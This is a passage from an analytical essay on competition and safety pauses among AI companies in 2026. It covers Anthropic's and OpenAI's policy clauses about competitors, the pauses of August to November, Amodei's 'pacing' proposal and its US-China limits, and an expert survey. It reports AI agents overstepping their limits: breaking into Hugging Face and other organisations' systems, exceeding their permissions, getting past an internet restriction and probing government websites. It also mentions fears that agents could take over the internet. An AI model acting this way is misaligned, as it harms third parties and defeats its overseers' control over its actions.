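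In its announcement, Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons for the rewrite: tests often couldn't establish whether a model had crossed a threshold, the political climate had turned against regulation, and a single company might be unable to meet the highest requirements. As an example of the third, it cited a RAND finding that security against the most capable state hackers is "currently not possible". This would give a company without rivals a reason to wait, but Anthropic treated it as a reason to drop the promise because it expected its rivals to carry on.

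Transformer's headline was "The end of voluntary pauses". Anthropic had earlier hoped for a "race to the top", in which companies copy each other's precautions, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind did adopt similar frameworks within months of its first policy. A weaker policy might spread in the same way. Anthropic revised its policy four more times by 8 July 2026, and the July edition of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) still lists the appendix on competitors.

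### Whether the rival is Chinese or American

Neither company names a country in its clause. OpenAI refers to "another frontier AI model developer" and Anthropic to "competitors".

DeepSeek's R1, published three months before OpenAI adopted its clause, could hardly have triggered it. OpenAI wrote in the same document that even its own best models, without safeguards, could not yet pose severe risks in areas such as biology and hacking, and R1 was no more capable. The developers most likely to reach the High threshold first were American, so the timing of R1 is weak evidence that OpenAI had China in mind. By late 2026, with Chinese open-weight models only months behind, a Chinese company could plausibly trigger the clause.

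Anthropic's second promise applies only if all its close competitors are careful. One Chinese laboratory whose precautions Anthropic couldn't check would release it from the promise, but so would one careless American laboratory, possibly xAI, which received a failing grade from the Future of Life Institute. Anthropic could therefore have written the same policy even if China had no AI industry.

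China may have contributed indirectly. Anthropic complained that American policy had shifted towards "AI competitiveness and economic growth", and officials had defended that shift by pointing to China. If fear of China kept the US government from setting rules for all American laboratories, each laboratory had less reason to trust the others to be careful. This link is an inference, since Anthropic doesn't make the argument.

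### What the companies held back in 2026

In July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test, and Anthropic disclosed that its models had got into the systems of three organisations during badly configured evaluations. Both companies then stopped some of their work. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* and Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describe the August pauses, and news agencies reported OpenAI's decisions in September. Several of the pauses affected reinforcement learning, a stage of training that rewards a model for succeeding at tasks.

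| Company | Announced or reported | What it held back | What preceded it | Until |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 18 August | Reinforcement learning to prepare its latest models for release | The Hugging Face attack | Two weeks |
| OpenAI | 18 August | Its largest planned run of reinforcement learning | The Hugging Face attack | 28 August |
| Anthropic | 31 August | External hacking evaluations and higher-risk training environments | The three intrusions | Several weeks for the training environments |
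| OpenAI | By 25 September | All other training, evaluation and running of its most capable models with tools | Agents exceeding their permissions | OpenAI is confident that it has added enough safeguards |
| OpenAI | 28 September | The October release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Internal tests in which it did not reliably stay within its authorised scope | Shelved |
| Anthropic | 30 November | Pre-training of its next model | No incident, according to Anthropic | January 2027 or later |

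Accounts of the pause on 25 September differ. The Press Trust of India reported that an agent had got past a restriction on internet access five days earlier, while the Associated Press linked the pause to agents that had probed US government websites over the summer.

OpenAI's caution in August came partly from its own framework, which requires the company to halt development of a model with Critical hacking ability until it has specified adequate safeguards. On 7 August OpenAI said it could not rule out that its new model, GPT-6 Astra, had reached that level, and it paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter controls. It confirmed the Critical rating on 1 September and began releasing the model two days later. The written precaution seems to have slowed OpenAI down despite competition, though only by weeks.

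Mark Zuckerberg said in mid-September that Meta had delayed its Muse model over safety and security concerns, according to ETV Bharat. He also implied that the industry as a whole did not need to slow down. His remarks are consistent with a company that will take precautions when it sees a problem but does not want to tie its schedule to its rivals'.

Anthropic's delay in November is the most interesting because it followed no new accident. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) reports that Anthropic moved the start of pre-training from November to January to protect its models better against theft and improve their alignment. Pre-training is the first large stage of training, in which a model learns from huge amounts of text and other data. Small-scale research continued. The company had already moved dozens of technical staff to safety and related work and was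 moving more than a hundred others. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI improving*, the delay helped it find and fix over 18,000 security problems in its internal systems. It had also paused the general release of new frontier models.

Anthropic had listed its shares on the stock market that month, and they rose about 8% in early trading on the day of the announcement. The rise suggests that investors didn't see the six-week delay as a disaster, but it is weak evidence because the same essay described how Claude had helped Anthropic replace outside software with its own, news that sent shares in several software companies down.

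### Amodei's limit on slowing down

The essay was a sequel to *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), in which Anthropic's chief executive had called on 12 September for the whole industry to slow down. He gave two reasons. AI had begun to speed up the development of its successors, a process known as recursive self-improvement. The Hugging Face attack also made him fear that in six to twelve months a more capable group of agents could take over the entire internet. He thought a pause would have made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak for people to learn much from them about controlling stronger ones, but he now believed that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk.

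Amodei uses "pacing" to mean giving companies time to make their models safe and outside evaluators time to check them, without halting training. He links the term to *Pacing the Frontier*, a letter from AI company staff. His plan has three steps. First, each company gives independent evaluators the same access as an employee, which Anthropic committed to doing unilaterally. Second, companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on unchecked progress. They need governments' help with this because some agreements between competitors could be illegal. Third, democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones.

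The second step has a limit. Kumari (2026) explains in *AI slow down* that Amodei thinks American companies can slow down only as far as their lead over China allows. If they went further, Chinese projects could move ahead, which he considers a significant risk to national security. He also wants tighter chip controls and better protection against theft, which he believes could widen the lead over the next three to five years. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because he thinks authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first.

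This is very close to the leader's position in the 2013 model when everyone's strength is known. The leader's safety level in that case is its lead divided by enmity. At an enmity of 1, it can give up at most its lead, which is Amodei's limit. At an enmity of 0.5, it could give up twice as much, because the runner-up would rather let a careful leader win than win recklessly itself. Amodei's limit thus implies that China would overtake whenever it could.

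The model also shows a problem with his chip controls. If they doubled America's lead but also raised enmity from 0.5 to 1, the leader would have no more room for safety than before. Beijing's reaction suggests this danger is real. China's commerce ministry attacked the essay. *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026) notes his demand that America stop selling China powerful chips and the equipment to make them.

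The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?* makes a similar criticism using Roussel and colleagues' model, in which a leader may pause while the laggard races to overtake it. The model's laggard stops when it fears a catastrophe more, but Amodei gives three paragraphs to chips and only one sentence to sharing information about incidents with Beijing. The article also doubts that anyone could verify a speed limit. Satellites could count missiles for the arms-control treaties of the 1970s, but a data centre training a model's successor looks the same from outside as one answering users' questions.

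Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, agrees with Amodei that America can't simply stop while China continues. But he thinks the danger of a Chinese lead has been asserted more than demonstrated, since a small advantage in models would not obviously lead to military domination. If he is right, America has more room to slow down than Amodei thinks.

### How much time the lead would buy

ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* puts China six to seven months behind the United States. It estimates that the gap would be 13 to 14 months if Chinese companies couldn't train on American models' answers, copy methods that already work or read what American researchers publish. If American companies slow down, Chinese companies lose some of this help, so the gap shrinks by less than the American delay. ChinaTalk expects that holding back releases would roughly preserve the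 American lead, while limits on computing power or on automated research would reduce it.

The 2013 model leaves this out because it holds each team's capability fixed. If ChinaTalk is right, a leader can take more precautions than its lead in months suggests.

Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, argues that America's real advantage over China is having about nine times as much computing power for AI, which matters more as AI does more of the research. He considers the objection that China might pool its computing power when America couldn't. This objection seems important because if five American companies split the American total equally, each would have only 1.8 times as much as a single Chinese project.

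Anthropic's actual delays are small by comparison. Six weeks is about a fifth of a lead of six to seven months. In November the company also said that it would wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it to improve future models' capabilities. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, calls this hopelessly inadequate. He supposes that six more generations of models might separate the start of rapid self-improvement from the most dangerous capabilities, in which case the waits would total 84 days.

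Amodei recommends that governments require a wait of 60 to 90 days. Over the same six generations, that adds up to 12 to 18 months, which is roughly the extra year or two he wanted but also two to three times the American lead. The actual delay would be shorter, because companies could keep working with older models while they waited. Even so, a law strong enough to provide the time Amodei wants might exceed his own limit, unless China also slowed down or lost as much from having nobody to follow as ChinaTalk suggests.

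### What specialists expect from competition

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* surveyed 272 specialists about 24 risks in late 2025. It used the Delphi method, in which participants give anonymous estimates over several rounds, read each other's reasons and may revise them. "Competitive dynamics" meant a race among developers or states that makes them more likely to release unsafe systems. The panel rated its average severity at 3.49 out of 5, tied with dangerous capabilities for the highest of all the risks.

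The panel estimated a 16.6% chance that competition would lead to a catastrophe within five years if companies and governments carried on as they were. A catastrophe meant, for example, more than a million deaths or $100 billion in losses. With practical countermeasures, only five risks stayed above 10%, and competition was not one of them. The panel seems to have considered competition one of the more treatable risks.

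These figures are opinions, and specialists who gave the same score may have imagined events as different in severity as a $100 billion loss and a million deaths. The definition also combines companies and states, so the study can't show whether the panel worried more about China and America or about OpenAI and Google. The panel answered before the pauses of 2026, which might have changed some minds.

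### Whether pauses after accidents count against the theory

The 2013 model cannot represent a pause that follows an accident, because its teams choose their precautions only once. In Fudenberg and Koh's *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, however, an accident that raises a company's estimate of the risk could move it from racing to holding back. OpenAI's August pauses are therefore compatible with the theory. A company whose agents have attacked another company also has legal and commercial reasons to stop, whatever its rivals are doing. The fact that the accidents happened does not prove that haste caused them.

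A better test is whether a company accepts a delay before anyone has been harmed, while a close rival could go ahead. OpenAI's decision on GPT-6.1 Astra comes closer to meeting this test, because internal tests prompted it and OpenAI gave up a planned release. Anthropic's November delay comes closer still. But both decisions followed a summer of accidents, and OpenAI's troubles may have made it easier for Anthropic to wait.

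Anthropic's February policy is a stronger case for the theory when judged by the four questions. The company dropped a definite precaution, an unconditional promise to stop, and wrote that it did so partly because of its competitors, who could be foreign or domestic. But Anthropic itself said that the reckless race it feared had not yet arrived. It had not yet weakened any safeguard when it weakened the promise, and nine months later it delayed a model anyway.

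The competition affecting the pauses appears to be mostly domestic. The companies' reported conditions for resuming concern their own safeguards, not the actions of Chinese companies. The heads of OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google DeepMind endorsed Amodei's essay within 48 hours, according to The New Indian Express, and Altman promised to match Anthropic on embedded evaluators. President Trump rejected slowing down. American companies were therefore at least copying one another's promises of restraint, while both governments resisted a general slowdown.

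Amodei thinks such copying is common. He asks recruits to tell the companies they turned down which responsible practice attracted them to Anthropic, and says those companies then become much more interested in it. thezvi replies in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Anthropic, by staying in front to set an example, also pushes its rivals to build powerful AI faster. Amodei concedes that being ahead speeds up the field, and that a company in second place can also set an example, though a less powerful one.

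Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, is more suspicious. He blames the danger on a few lightly regulated companies competing for customers and investors' money, and points out that Anthropic was winning that contest when its chief executive proposed slowing it down. The leading company has the most to gain from an agreement that preserves everyone's position. But Anthropic began its November delay without such an agreement, and has said it will extend the delay if its safety work isn't good enough by January. An extension would be a harder test of its promises, especially if a rival has released a better model by then.
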